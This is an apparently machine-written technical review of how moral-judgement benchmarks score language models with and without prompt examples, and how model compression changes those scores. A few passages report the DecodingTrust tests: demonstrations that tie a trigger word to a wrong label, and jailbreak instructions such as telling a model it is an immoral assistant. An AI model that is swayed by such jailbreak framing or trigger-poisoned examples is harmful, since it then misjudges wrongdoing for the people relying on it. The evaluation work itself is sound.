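# Zero-shot and few-shot ethical reasoning in language models, and what happens to it when models are made smaller

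## Background on moral judgement tests, prompts and smaller models

Researchers test the moral judgement of language models by giving them short descriptions of actions and comparing their answers with labels people gave the same descriptions. A set of these labelled descriptions is called a moral judgement benchmark. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only instructions and the description to judge. In few-shot prompting, it also gets a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before that description.

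Zero-shot and few-shot prompting often give different scores for the same model, and the difference can grow when engineers compress the model, or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, found that one kind of compression lowered zero-shot scores on a moral test and that including examples in the prompt recovered part of the loss. The smaller model may have lost moral judgement, or it may have kept that judgement but need examples to apply it. It is also possible that wording and examples produce much of the score in any model. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing what a model does with a prompt, where the test's labels come from, and what compression does to a network.

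### Prompts, base models and chat models

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. To produce an answer, a program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. The prompt is the text that the user supplies at the start. After the prompt "I read my friend's diary without asking. This action is", a model might assign 70% to "wrong" and 15% to "not", and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

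These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with "7B" in its name has about seven billion weights. Prompting does not change them, so any gain from demonstrations comes through in-context learning, the use of material in the prompt to do a task. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on new examples.

Developers commonly release a model in two versions, a base model and a chat model. They train the base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, so it is good at continuing documents. Given only the question "Is it wrong to read a friend's diary?", a base model may answer, but it may also continue with a second question, because many documents that contain one question contain a list of them. The chat model is a base model with further training to follow instructions and avoid unsafe output. It will usually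 answer the question, but it may decline.

The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence on compression. Asante and colleagues compressed the 13-billion-weight base version of Meta's LLaMA-2 and a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, used only instruction-trained models. Zero-shot questions, moral or not, are harder for a base model to answer.

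### Four datasets of moral judgements

Most of the evidence on compressed models comes from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built it around five strands of moral thought in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. The items below are invented examples in the style of each part.

| Part of ETHICS | What the model has to decide | Invented item, with its label |
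|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | "I found my sister's bank card and bought myself shoes with it." Wrong |
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | "I usually give Tom a lift to work, but I didn't today because he owns a green umbrella." Unreasonable |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty said to go with a role, is reasonable | "Could you lock up the shop?" "But you sold the shop last week." Reasonable |
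| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a named trait | "Ana handed in the wallet she had found on the train." Honest: fits |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | "I missed the bus and walked home in sunshine" ranks above "I missed the bus and walked home in hail" |

Commonsense morality matters most in what follows because Asante and colleagues used only this part, and only its short items of one or two sentences. Its labels are "wrong" and "not wrong". Hendrycks and colleagues asked each writer for one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong, so "not wrong" covers kind, neutral and mildly dubious acts. The writers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain who worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for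 small paid tasks. Five other workers then relabelled each short item, and it was kept only if at least four of them agreed.

The part also has long items of up to six paragraphs, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement among voters. They also told writers to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing. The test therefore consists, by design, of easy cases on which nearly everyone in the labelling population agrees.

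ETHICS items that were easy for people were not always easy for the language models of 2020. The benchmark has an ordinary test set and a "hard" one, made up of items that two small models had tended to get wrong. RoBERTa-large, one of the models of that period, was fine-tuned on the ETHICS training items and scored 90.4% on the ordinary commonsense set and 63.4% on the hard one. An accuracy figure for ETHICS is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which part of the benchmark, which length of item and which test set it refers to.

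*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) uses a different unit, the rule of thumb. Paid workers read about 104,000 one-sentence situations and wrote about 292,000 rules that the situations brought to mind. The situations came from two Reddit forums, a corpus of everyday stories and the archive of the advice column Dear Abby. Each rule joins a judgement to an action. In an invented example, a worker reads "Not giving back a ladder I borrowed from my neighbour" and writes "It's rude to hang on to things you've borrowed". A worker then rates the action, hanging on to borrowed things, as "bad" on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". *Social Chemistry 101* instructs that worker to record what the rule's wording implies and leave out personal opinion. A separate field records disagreement as an estimate of how many people would accept the rule. *TrustGPT* (2023),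 a benchmark for testing chat models, groups the dataset's many labels into positive, negative and neutral behaviour.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) keeps disagreement in its labels by counting commenters' votes on 32,766 anecdotes from the Reddit forum that also supplied the long ETHICS items. Commenters choose among five verdicts: the author is in the wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. An invented anecdote might read: "I'd promised my flatmate the desk for the week of her exam. On the last night I asked for it back because friends were online for a game. She called me selfish. Am I in the wrong?" Its record might show nine votes for "author", two for "everybody" and none for the rest, so its label would be "author".

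Because voters split on many stories, no one can expect a perfect score. Lourie and colleagues estimated the score of an ideal predictor given the exact split of community opinion on every story, but not the particular votes that were collected. It would reach about 0.71 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and counts the five verdicts equally, while the people they tested reached 0.49. A score that would be poor on ETHICS can therefore be respectable on Scruples. A second part of the dataset pairs 10,000 short actions and records which action in each pair Mechanical Turk workers found less ethical.

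Each MoralChoice scenario describes a situation and two actions, and the model chooses which it would take. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) divides the dataset into 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is clearly preferable, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, where neither is. For example, a low-ambiguity scenario might be that you scrape a colleague's car while borrowing it, and you can either tell her and offer to pay or park it with the scrape against a wall. A high-ambiguity scenario might be that your brother, who is recovering from a breakdown, asks whether your parents have cut him out of their will. They have, and you can either tell him or say that you don't know.

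Accuracy can be calculated only for the low-ambiguity half. For the other half, Scherrer and colleagues measured which action a model favours and how strongly, by adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that amount to choosing that action. Two OpenAI models drafted the scenarios around the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "do not deceive", and people then checked the drafts by hand. When a model does well on the low-ambiguity half, its choices match a contrast that another model wrote and people approved.

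Studies of compression sometimes combine these sources into a single number. Lin and colleagues' "ethics" percentage averages results on tasks from ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and MoralChoice, so quite different changes in behaviour can produce the same change in the percentage.

### What a score measures, and whose labels it uses

A score on any of these tests is the rate at which a model's answers agree with the dataset's labels. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten ways of prompting on ETHICS and Scruples, states that its tasks test agreement with dataset labels and the stability of responses, and do not test "internal moral grounding". The ethics statement of *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset for testing models' understanding of ethics, cautions that a label given by several annotators does not make an action morally correct. *A Word on Machine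 Ethics* (2021) criticises Delphi, a model trained on a large stock of crowdsourced moral judgements, and argues that it can only approximate the judgements of the population behind its training data.

That population is fairly narrow for the datasets here. Of the 137 workers behind Social Chemistry 101, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Scruples reflects the judgements of people who commented on one English-language forum between November 2018 and April 2019, and Lourie and colleagues warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

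How much the choice of labellers matters depends on the kind of item. Hendrycks and colleagues had English-speaking workers in India relabel the commonsense test set, with ten workers for each short item, and the majority verdict matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. They suspected that idioms and misreadings caused many of the mismatches, and that moral disagreement caused fewer. The choice of labellers seems to shift the answers on blatant cases by a few percentage points at most, but one comparison between two groups of English speakers cannot show how widely this holds.

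Social Chemistry 101 is less reliable. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that a single annotator labelled most of its rules. They examined the 400 rules for which 50 annotators each had estimated how many people would agree. Agreement among these estimates was −0.032, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This shows that people from one country had little shared sense of how widely these norms hold. It does not show that the good-and-bad labels are arbitrary, because judging whether an action is good or bad is easier than guessing other people's opinions.

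Even a high rate of agreement doesn't show why a model agrees. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) picked 500 items from ETHICS, 100 from each part, and asked people and models for a verdict on each. For three of the parts, they also asked for reasons, chosen from a fixed list that included harm, promise-keeping and respect. Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. The reasons matched much less well. On commonsense items, the overlap between a model's reasons and a person's averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical reasons.

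People did not agree closely about reasons either. The overlap between two human annotators averaged 0.42, only a little higher, while the commercial models' overlap with one another was 0.69. These models appear to share a moral vocabulary that is more uniform than the human one and somewhat different from it. Machidon and colleagues also caution that the reasons a model states may not be what caused its verdict. "Ethical reasoning" in this literature mostly means matching labels, and the rest of the evidence is best read that way.

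### Four ways to compress a model

A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, or rectangular tables of numbers. At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, too much for most phones. The four main compression methods all start with a trained model and approximate it with one that needs less memory or computation.

**Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest of 16 grid points. Lin and colleagues divide the weight by a step size, round the result to a whole number from 0 to 15, and multiply by the step size again. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.537 becomes 5.37, then 5, then 0.5, an error of 0.037. A weight of 2.3 is beyond the end of the grid, so it becomes 1.5. Practical schemes shift the grid so that it also covers negative weights. Going from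 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to roughly a quarter. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, are designed to limit the harm from rounding without retraining the model. GPTQ adjusts for the errors as it rounds, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most for the model's internal signals.

**Pruning** sets some weights to zero or removes parts of the network. The simplest rule removes the weights closest to zero. Unstructured pruning allows zeros anywhere, but this does little for speed because ordinary hardware still processes the whole matrix. Under 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero, a regular pattern that NVIDIA's graphics processors can use to run faster. For example, 0.8, −0.1, 0.05, −0.6 becomes 0.8, 0, 0, −0.6, which loses little. The loss is greater when all four weights are large. Suppose one group is 0.8, −0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and the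 next is 0.1, 0.05, −0.02, 0.1. Unstructured pruning by half could remove only the second group, but the 2:4 rule has to remove −0.7 and 0.6 from the first and keeps two negligible weights in the second. Wanda and SparseGPT, the usual methods for language models, consider more than weight size when choosing what to remove. Wanda also uses the signals that pass through each weight, and SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

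**Low-rank factorisation** replaces a large matrix with the product of two thinner ones. For example, a table with the rows 2, 4, 6 and 1, 2, 3 is exactly the product of the column 2, 1 and the row 1, 2, 3, which together hold five numbers instead of six. Real weight matrices do not factor this exactly, so the product is only an approximation. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, writes the matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each with a "singular value" that gives its size, and keeps only the r largest. An n by m matrix then needs r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, which has a million numbers, that is 200,000 at r = 100, but there is no saving at r = 500.

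Asante and colleagues describe how severely they compress a model by a percentage k, the share of the sum of all singular values that they keep. This is different from the share of the model that remains, though the two are easily confused. For example, if a 4 by 4 matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 3 and 2, keeping the first two gives a k of 75%, but the two factors hold 2 × (4 + 4) = 16 numbers, as many as the original matrix.

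**Distillation** trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger "teacher", which contain more information than a single correct answer. For example, if the teacher's raw scores are 2 for "wrong" and 0 for "fine", exponentiating them and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Distillation often divides the raw scores by a "temperature" first. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%, which gives the less likely answer more influence on training. If the student gives 60% and 40% at the same temperature, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of mismatch, is about 0.038. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this divergence across many texts.

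Distillation studies differ on where the student model gets its starting weights. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) counts distillation as compression only if the student is derived directly from the teacher, typically by pruning the teacher and then training what is left to imitate the original. Lin and colleagues instead took an existing Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights and trained it further on the outputs of the seven-billion-weight version. Their student had already learned from text on its own, so their experiment tests whether a teacher can improve a small model, not what a large model retains when it is made smaller.

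### Training a small model from scratch

The alternative to compression is to train a small network on text from scratch, as with the 360-million-weight version of SmolLM2 and the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5. Such a model inherits no weights from a larger one, so it learned any regularities in moral language within its own limited capacity, whereas a quantised, pruned or factorised model is a damaged copy of one that had more capacity. Asante and colleagues point out that training even a small model takes computing power and data that most organisations cannot get, and that compressing an existing model avoids most of this requirement.

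Comparing the two kinds of model requires deciding what "small" means. Capacity, or how much a model can represent, depends roughly on how many weights it has and their precision. A model with 1.5 billion weights at 4 bits each occupies about 0.75 gigabytes, and one with 0.5 billion weights at 16 bits occupies about 1 gigabyte. Lin and colleagues treat these as alternatives for the same device, although the first has three times as many weights.

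## How a moral judgement test is given with and without examples

To put an item from a moral judgement benchmark to a model, a tester turns it into a prompt and then turns the model's output back into a label. Take an invented commonsense item, "I told my neighbour I had fed her cat all weekend, but I had forgotten", which carries the label "wrong". A complete zero-shot prompt for it might be:

```
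Please answer with "wrong" or "not wrong".

I told my neighbour I had fed her cat all weekend, but I had forgotten.
Reaction: this is
```

A few-shot prompt puts solved items between the instruction and the question. This one has four demonstrations:

```
Please answer with "wrong" or "not wrong".

I gave my seat on the bus to a man on crutches.
Reaction: this is not wrong

I read my flatmate's love letters aloud at a party.
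Reaction: this is wrong

I put salt in my colleague's sugar jar because she got the promotion.
Reaction: this is wrong

I took the last biscuit after everyone else said they were full.
Reaction: this is not wrong

I told my neighbour I had fed her cat all weekend, but I had forgotten.
Reaction: this is
```

Both prompts end mid-sentence because a language model continues text, and a label is the obvious way to finish the line. In the zero-shot prompt, only the instruction indicates which labels to use. The few-shot prompt shows them in four completed lines, so a base model that follows instructions poorly can still copy the pattern.

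Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each message starts and who sent it. Testers usually wrap the prompt in the same markers, which make up the model's chat template. The demonstrations can then be written as an invented conversation in which the user sends each item and the model replies with the item's label. For *CMoralEval*, a moral benchmark in Chinese, Yu, Leng and colleagues (2024) used each model's own template, or LLaMA-2's if the model came without one. A borrowed template may lower a model's accuracy, because the model was not trained on those markers.

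### The tester's other choices

Published moral tests have used between three and 32 demonstrations. When the tester draws a small number at random, the balance of labels depends on chance. If half the items in the set are labelled "wrong", more than a third of five-item draws split four to one or more unevenly. With 32 items, about one draw in five splits 20 to 12 or more unevenly. A tester can avoid this by fixing how many demonstrations of each label to include, as in the prompt above.

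The order of the demonstrations can affect a model's answers. Five demonstrations can be arranged in 120 different orders, and a study that runs each item once tries only one of them. In *DecodingTrust*, a broad set of safety tests for OpenAI's models, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) planted demonstrations that tied a trigger word to a wrong label. These misled the models most when they were placed close to the final question.

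Demonstrations usually come from the same dataset as the test items. Thomas and colleagues use five, none of which is also a test item, and warn that any gain may not extend to other kinds of moral question. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) chose demonstrations for each question by finding similar training items with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This significantly improved GPT-4's scores. For the cat item, the search might return other items in which someone lies about a promised favour. The more closely the examples resemble the question, the more the test measures whether a model can apply the verdict from a similar case.

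The permitted labels also affect what the test measures. Thomas and colleagues replace the ETHICS labels "wrong" and "not wrong" with "unacceptable" and "acceptable". A model could reasonably call a mildly dubious act unacceptable and be marked incorrect, because ETHICS counts such acts as "not wrong".

Finally, the tester has to choose a sampling temperature, which affects how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. It works on the raw scores in the same way as the temperature in distillation. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to their probability, so a model that gives "wrong" a probability of 70% will answer differently on different runs. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token. Wang and colleagues used temperature 0, as did Thomas and colleagues. Thomas and colleagues also generated only one answer per prompt, so their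 results don't measure how much answers vary between runs.

### Two ways to read an answer

A tester can get a verdict without having the model generate text. The tester appends each permitted label to the prompt, runs the model on each version, and picks the label the model gives the highest probability. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of bias in language models, uses this method on questions with four lettered options.

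Comparing label probabilities puts longer labels at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Suppose that, after "this is", a model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.30 and "not" a probability of 0.25, and that after "not" it gives "wrong" 0.90. The full label "not wrong" then has a probability of 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, so "wrong" scores higher. A common correction is to average the logarithms of each label's token probabilities. This gives −1.20 for "wrong" and −0.75 for "not wrong", so "not wrong" now scores higher, even though the model and the prompt are the same.

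The probability a model gives a piece of text also depends on how naturally the text continues what came before, whatever its moral content. Yu and colleagues' benchmark includes a check for this. One of the three options for each question continues the story with a morally neutral action that a model is likely to give a high probability. A model that picks the most probable continuation regardless of the moral point should choose this option.

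The alternative is to let the model write and then search its text for a label. This takes more computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which compares ways of scoring the same benchmark, counts one run of the network for each candidate answer under the first method and one run for each token written under the second. The second method also needs a parser, a small program that finds the label, and "wrong" and "not wrong" are hard to parse because one contains the other. A parser that looks for "wrong" first will misread every "not wrong". Even a careful parser may misread "I can't say whether that was wrong", which contains a permitted label but gives no verdict. Thomas and colleagues parse free text and acknowledge that ambiguous formats are a risk, especially in long answers.

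According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training chat models, developers mostly test base models, which lack a question-and-answer format, by comparing probabilities, and test models after further training by matching generated text. The choice of method can change the result. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compared scoring methods on the same questions. Comparing labels gave the best results for every model except one trained to follow instructions, which did slightly better when it wrote freely. LLaMA-7B, a small base model, did rather poorly overall, and free writing was among its worst methods. The choice of method also seemed to matter more for weak models than for strong ones, though this was a judgement from looking at the graphs. If this holds, the choice matters for testing compressed models,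 which tend to be weaker.

A test can produce a non-answer, an output with none of the permitted labels, only when the model generates text. Suppose that after compression a model gives a probability of 3% to "wrong", 1% to "not wrong" and 96% to unrelated text. A tester who compares the probabilities of the two labels will record "wrong". A tester who lets the model write will probably get an irrelevant sentence and have to decide how to handle it. A chat model can also give a non-answer by declining to judge, or by reaching its token limit during a preamble.

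Comparing labels avoids this decision but also hides the failure. Yu and colleagues used this method on 26 Chinese models, and most scored close to a third, which is what guessing among three options would give. A model could get such a score whether it writes fluent but poor moral verdicts or cannot write a verdict at all.

### Counting the non-answers

Let N be the number of items in a test, A the number that the model answers with a permitted label, and C the number it answers correctly. If non-answers count as wrong, the reported accuracy is C/N, which is the product of two other quantities:

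C/N = (A/N) × (C/A)

or, in words, reported accuracy = coverage × accuracy on answered items. If the tester leaves non-answers out, the reported accuracy is C/A alone. Two invented models show how much can depend on this choice.

| | Items answered, of 1,000 | Correct | Accuracy with non-answers left out | Accuracy with non-answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 540 | 90% | 54% |
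| Model B | 980 | 784 | 80% | 78.4% |

Model A is better by the first measure and much worse by the second. The first is more useful for judging how good a model's verdicts are, and the second for someone who needs a verdict on every case. But the first measure scores the two models on different items. Model A may have answered the 600 easiest and skipped the rest. A fairer comparison uses only the items that both models answered. Similarly, when Thomas and colleagues compare two prompts for the same model, they use only the items for which both prompts gave valid results.

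The formula also shows how examples can raise a model's score without improving its judgement. Suppose that 80% of the verdicts a model gives are right, with or without examples. If it answers 60% of items without examples and all of them with examples, its reported accuracy rises from 48% to 80% because the examples have taught it to produce a label every time.

The 48% in that example is below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced two-way test, although the model judges fairly well. When non-answers count as wrong, a score below chance may only mean that coverage is low. When the tester leaves non-answers out, the model's answers may tend to be the opposite of the labels, the parser may be misreading them, or most of the answered items may share one label. For example, a model that always writes "not wrong" will score far below 50% if most of the items it answers are labelled "wrong".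 To separate these cases, readers need both coverage and accuracy on answered items, not just one combined figure.

### GPT-3 and the first few-shot test, 2020

The procedure goes back to the paper that introduced the ETHICS benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models on the benchmark's training items, but they tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model, using only examples in the prompt. For short commonsense items, they gave 32 solved examples, each followed by "reaction: this is" and the label. Long items left less room, so for those they used eight short examples and the word "Verdict" instead. They published no zero-shot score, so we can't tell from the paper how much the examples helped.

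GPT-3 scored 73.3% on the ordinary commonsense test set, which mixes short and long items, against 90.4% for the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. On the hard set GPT-3 scored higher, with 66.0% against 63.4%. This may be partly because Hendrycks and colleagues picked the hard items using two small models, one of which was a distilled relative of RoBERTa. A set chosen this way should be harder for RoBERTa-large than for an unrelated model.

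The hard set also shows that a score can fall below chance without non-answers being the cause. A simple baseline that averaged the meanings of an item's words and ignored their order scored 62.9% on the ordinary set and 44.0% on the hard one. The filter had favoured items whose surface cues point to the wrong label, so the baseline, which relied on those cues, did worse than guessing.

GPT-3 was a base model from before chat training became standard, and newer models passed its scores long ago. Later tests, however, reused the 32 short demonstrations and the two prompt templates.

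### DecodingTrust, 2023

Wang and colleagues adapted this test to chat models. They ran it on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are also outdated now, but later work on compression used their protocol. The main experiment used the ordinary commonsense test set of 2,109 short and 1,776 long items. For short items, the zero-shot prompt asked for "wrong" or "not wrong", much like the one at the start of this section. For long items, a fuller instruction asked whether the author of the post was in the wrong "according to commonsense morality". The few-shot prompts put 32 randomly chosen short training items before a short test item, and eight short ones before a long test item. The models could write at most 20 tokens.

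Adding examples made the prompts much longer. Wang and colleagues reported about 47 tokens for a short item without examples and about 970 with them. Running GPT-4 on all the short items cost $5.50 without examples and $64.04 with them.

For long items, the zero-shot and few-shot prompts differed in more than the examples. The zero-shot prompt opened by calling the model a helpful assistant. The few-shot prompt called it a "pattern-following" assistant and included an invented reply in which the model cheerfully agreed to do the task. A small difference between the two scores could come from these additions.

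Wang and colleagues also used a second dataset, from *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021). It covers 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the morally significant events as good or bad, for the player or for others, on a scale of one to three. Murder rates three and theft two. Wang and colleagues took 5,000 scenes from these games, each made up of an action and its result. An invented example is "throw stone at gull" and "The gull shrieks and drops into the sea." The model had to answer "good", "bad" or "neutral".

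Here the few-shot prompt had only three examples, drawn at random. If the three labels were equally common, more than three quarters of such prompts would have lacked an example of at least one label, although the instructions listed all three.

The table gives the accuracy of both models in per cent, including the results for the other four parts of ETHICS.

| Test | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-3.5, few-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot |
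|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, short items | 92.7 | 95.0 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| Commonsense, long items | 76.0 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Commonsense, all items | 85.1 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| Justice | 78.6 | 87.9 | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Deontology | 64.5 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 94.0 |
| Virtue ethics | 93.0 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.6 |
| Utilitarianism | 93.9 | 94.8 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| Jiminy Cricket | 73.9 | 77.9 | 78.6 | 82.4 |

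On short commonsense items, the part that matters most for compression, examples added about two percentage points to scores that were already high. On long items, GPT-4 did slightly worse with examples, perhaps because one-sentence examples don't help much in judging a six-paragraph account of a quarrel. The exception is deontology, where examples raised GPT-4's score by 35 points. It seems more likely that GPT-4 learned from the 32 examples where the annotators drew the line between "reasonable" and "unreasonable" than that it learned to tell a good excuse from a bad one. Whatever the cause, a large gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores can appear in a big, uncompressed model.

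Wang and colleagues compare these figures with the 2020 results for fine-tuned models, but the justice, deontology and virtue ethics scores were calculated differently in the two studies. Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit in those parts only when a model classified every item in a related group correctly, so random guessing scored 6.3% on justice. Wang and colleagues scored each item separately. If GPT-3.5's errors on justice were independent of one another, its 87.9% would be equivalent to about 60% on groups of four, roughly level with the best fine-tuned model of 2020.

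### How DecodingTrust treats non-answers

Wang and colleagues describe more than one rule for scoring non-answers. For classification tasks in general, they count refusals and invented labels as wrong. In the ethics chapter, they calculate accuracy only over the items to which a model gives a definite answer. In an appendix that extends the test to openly available models, their formula again divides by all the items. The appendix repeats the ethics chapter's short-item scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so either these models answered nearly every item or Wang and colleagues reused the earlier scores without recalculating them.

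One of the published combined commonsense scores may leave out unanswered items. Averaging the scores on short and long items, weighted by the number of each, reproduces three of the four combined scores. For the fourth, few-shot GPT-3.5, the average is 87.4%, but the published figure is 87.9%. Leaving out about 200 unanswered long items would explain the difference, but so would a misprint.

The rule matters more for the open models. All six had about seven billion weights and scored higher on short items with examples than without. Vicuna gained most, from 58.9% to 83.9%. Llama 2's chat version went from 71.9% to 79.7%, Alpaca from 53.4% to 68.3% and Falcon from 50.7% to 62.5%, while MPT and RedPajama gained only about two points each and stayed close to chance. Without coverage figures, readers cannot tell how much of Vicuna's 25-point gain came from better verdicts and how much from more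 usable ones.

Alpaca without examples and MPT with examples both scored 53.39%, or 1,126 of the 2,109 items. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if both models gave every item the same label and that label was correct for 1,126 of them. A model can therefore score just above 50% without responding to the content of the items.

The protocol also measures how often a model fails to recognise immoral actions when it is given misleading text. Wang and colleagues wrote five "jailbreaking" instructions, such as telling the model that it is an immoral assistant, and five evasive sentences that present a bad act as, for example, unintentional. Averaged over the five jailbreaking instructions, the failure rate was 19.9% for GPT-3.5, 54.5% for GPT-4, and 100% for Alpaca and MPT. They suggest that GPT-4 follows instructions more closely than GPT-3.5, including bad ones. However, the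 formula in the appendix counts any output other than the correct label as a failure, so a model that responded to the instructions with gibberish would also get 100%.

The overall "machine ethics" score in DecodingTrust is the average of four numbers: zero-shot accuracy, few-shot accuracy, and the rates at which the model withstands the two kinds of misleading text. GPT-3.5 scores 86.4 and GPT-4 scores 76.6, although GPT-4 is more accurate on short items both with and without examples.

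Asante and colleagues reused much of this protocol in their study of low-rank compression, including the short commonsense items, the two labels, the comparison of zero-shot with few-shot prompts and the five jailbreaking instructions. They also followed the ethics chapter in reporting accuracy only on scenarios where the model gives a definitive answer. If they applied that rule throughout, non-answers cannot directly lower their accuracy figures. Lin and colleagues drew their tests from a different collection, TrustLLM, so the two studies' ethics scores are not on the same scale.

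## The view that a smaller model loses moral judgement

The simplest explanation for a low score after compression is that the model has lost knowledge it needs to make moral judgements. On this view, a model's knowledge of which acts people call wrong is stored in its weights, and a rougher approximation of those weights preserves less of it. Examples in the prompt can supply some of the missing information, but without them the model has only what its weights retain. Scores should therefore fall as compression gets heavier, with or without examples, and examples should make up for only part of the loss.

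The main evidence comes from Asante and colleagues, who posted their study of low-rank factorisation in November 2025 and published a revised version in July 2026.

### The low-rank study

Asante and colleagues compressed the 13-billion-weight base version of LLaMA-2 with three methods, SVD, FWSVD and BASEL. All three drop some of the simple matrices, or components, in a singular value decomposition, but they differ in how they choose which to drop.

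SVD keeps the components with the largest singular values. This gives the closest approximation to the original matrix possible at that rank, but it doesn't take into account what the model will be used for. FWSVD first estimates how much each weight matters for a chosen task by measuring how strongly the model's error on that task responds to small changes in the weight. It then approximates the important weights more closely than the others. *Basis Selection* (Li, Asante and colleagues, 2024) introduced BASEL, which retrains only the singular values on examples of the chosen task. Components that don't help with the task end up with small values, and BASEL prunes them in stages. It also trains a few new components to compensate.

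Li and colleagues found that one of these components in the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 favoured the words "iOS", "iPhone" and "Xcode", and another favoured "Massachusetts", "Illinois" and "Chicago". A model that only has to solve maths problems needs neither component. Li and colleagues chose maths and programming as their tasks, so nothing in their procedure protected components that help with moral questions.

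For each method, Asante and colleagues made versions of the model that keep 70%, 50% and 30% of the sum of the singular values. An earlier version of the paper described these percentages as shares of the model's parameters and put the 50% versions at about seven billion weights, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

They tested the models on the 2,109 short items in the ordinary ETHICS commonsense test set, with and without demonstrations from the training items. They also compressed a Qwen-2.5 model, but tested it only for privacy and resistance to deliberately altered text. All the ethics results therefore come from one original model and its compressed versions. The table gives percentage accuracy for the original model, the three SVD versions and the most heavily compressed BASEL version.

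| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain from examples, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 52.92 | 63.11 | 10.19 |
| SVD, 70% kept | 41.87 | 64.77 | 22.90 |
| SVD, 50% kept | 12.84 | 56.71 | 43.87 |
| SVD, 30% kept | 5.01 | 53.44 | 48.43 |
| BASEL, 30% kept | 7.48 | 17.92 | 10.44 |

The highest few-shot score, 77.15%, came from FWSVD with 70% kept.

Asante and colleagues conclude that low-rank factorisation weakens a model's ethical alignment and that examples in the prompt partly restore it. They add that alignment generally drops more between 70% and 50% than between 50% and 30%. In the earlier version, they suggested that compressed models need demonstrations to reason morally, probably because compression removes implicit knowledge from the deeper layers.

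### Signs of a real loss

The SVD results mostly fit the prediction. Zero-shot accuracy falls at every step, from 52.92% to 5.01%. Few-shot accuracy rises slightly at 70% and then falls. An unlucky choice of prompt alone could not easily explain the decline, because the test stays the same while the scores keep falling as the compression gets heavier.

The few-shot scores are better evidence of lost judgement than the zero-shot scores. Zero-shot scores of 12.84% and 5.01% are so far below chance that they may reflect missing answers more than wrong ones. With examples, the original model scores about 13 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The SVD models score about 15 points above it at 70%, 7 points at 50% and 3 points at 30%.

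Even those 3 points may mean nothing. SVD at 30% got only one more item right than Alpaca and MPT in DecodingTrust, and those two models may have given every item the same label. Examples raised the SVD model's score by 48 points, but possibly only to the level of a model that ignores what each item describes. BASEL at 30% did not reach even that level. If so, the examples helped the SVD model answer in the right form but restored very little judgement.

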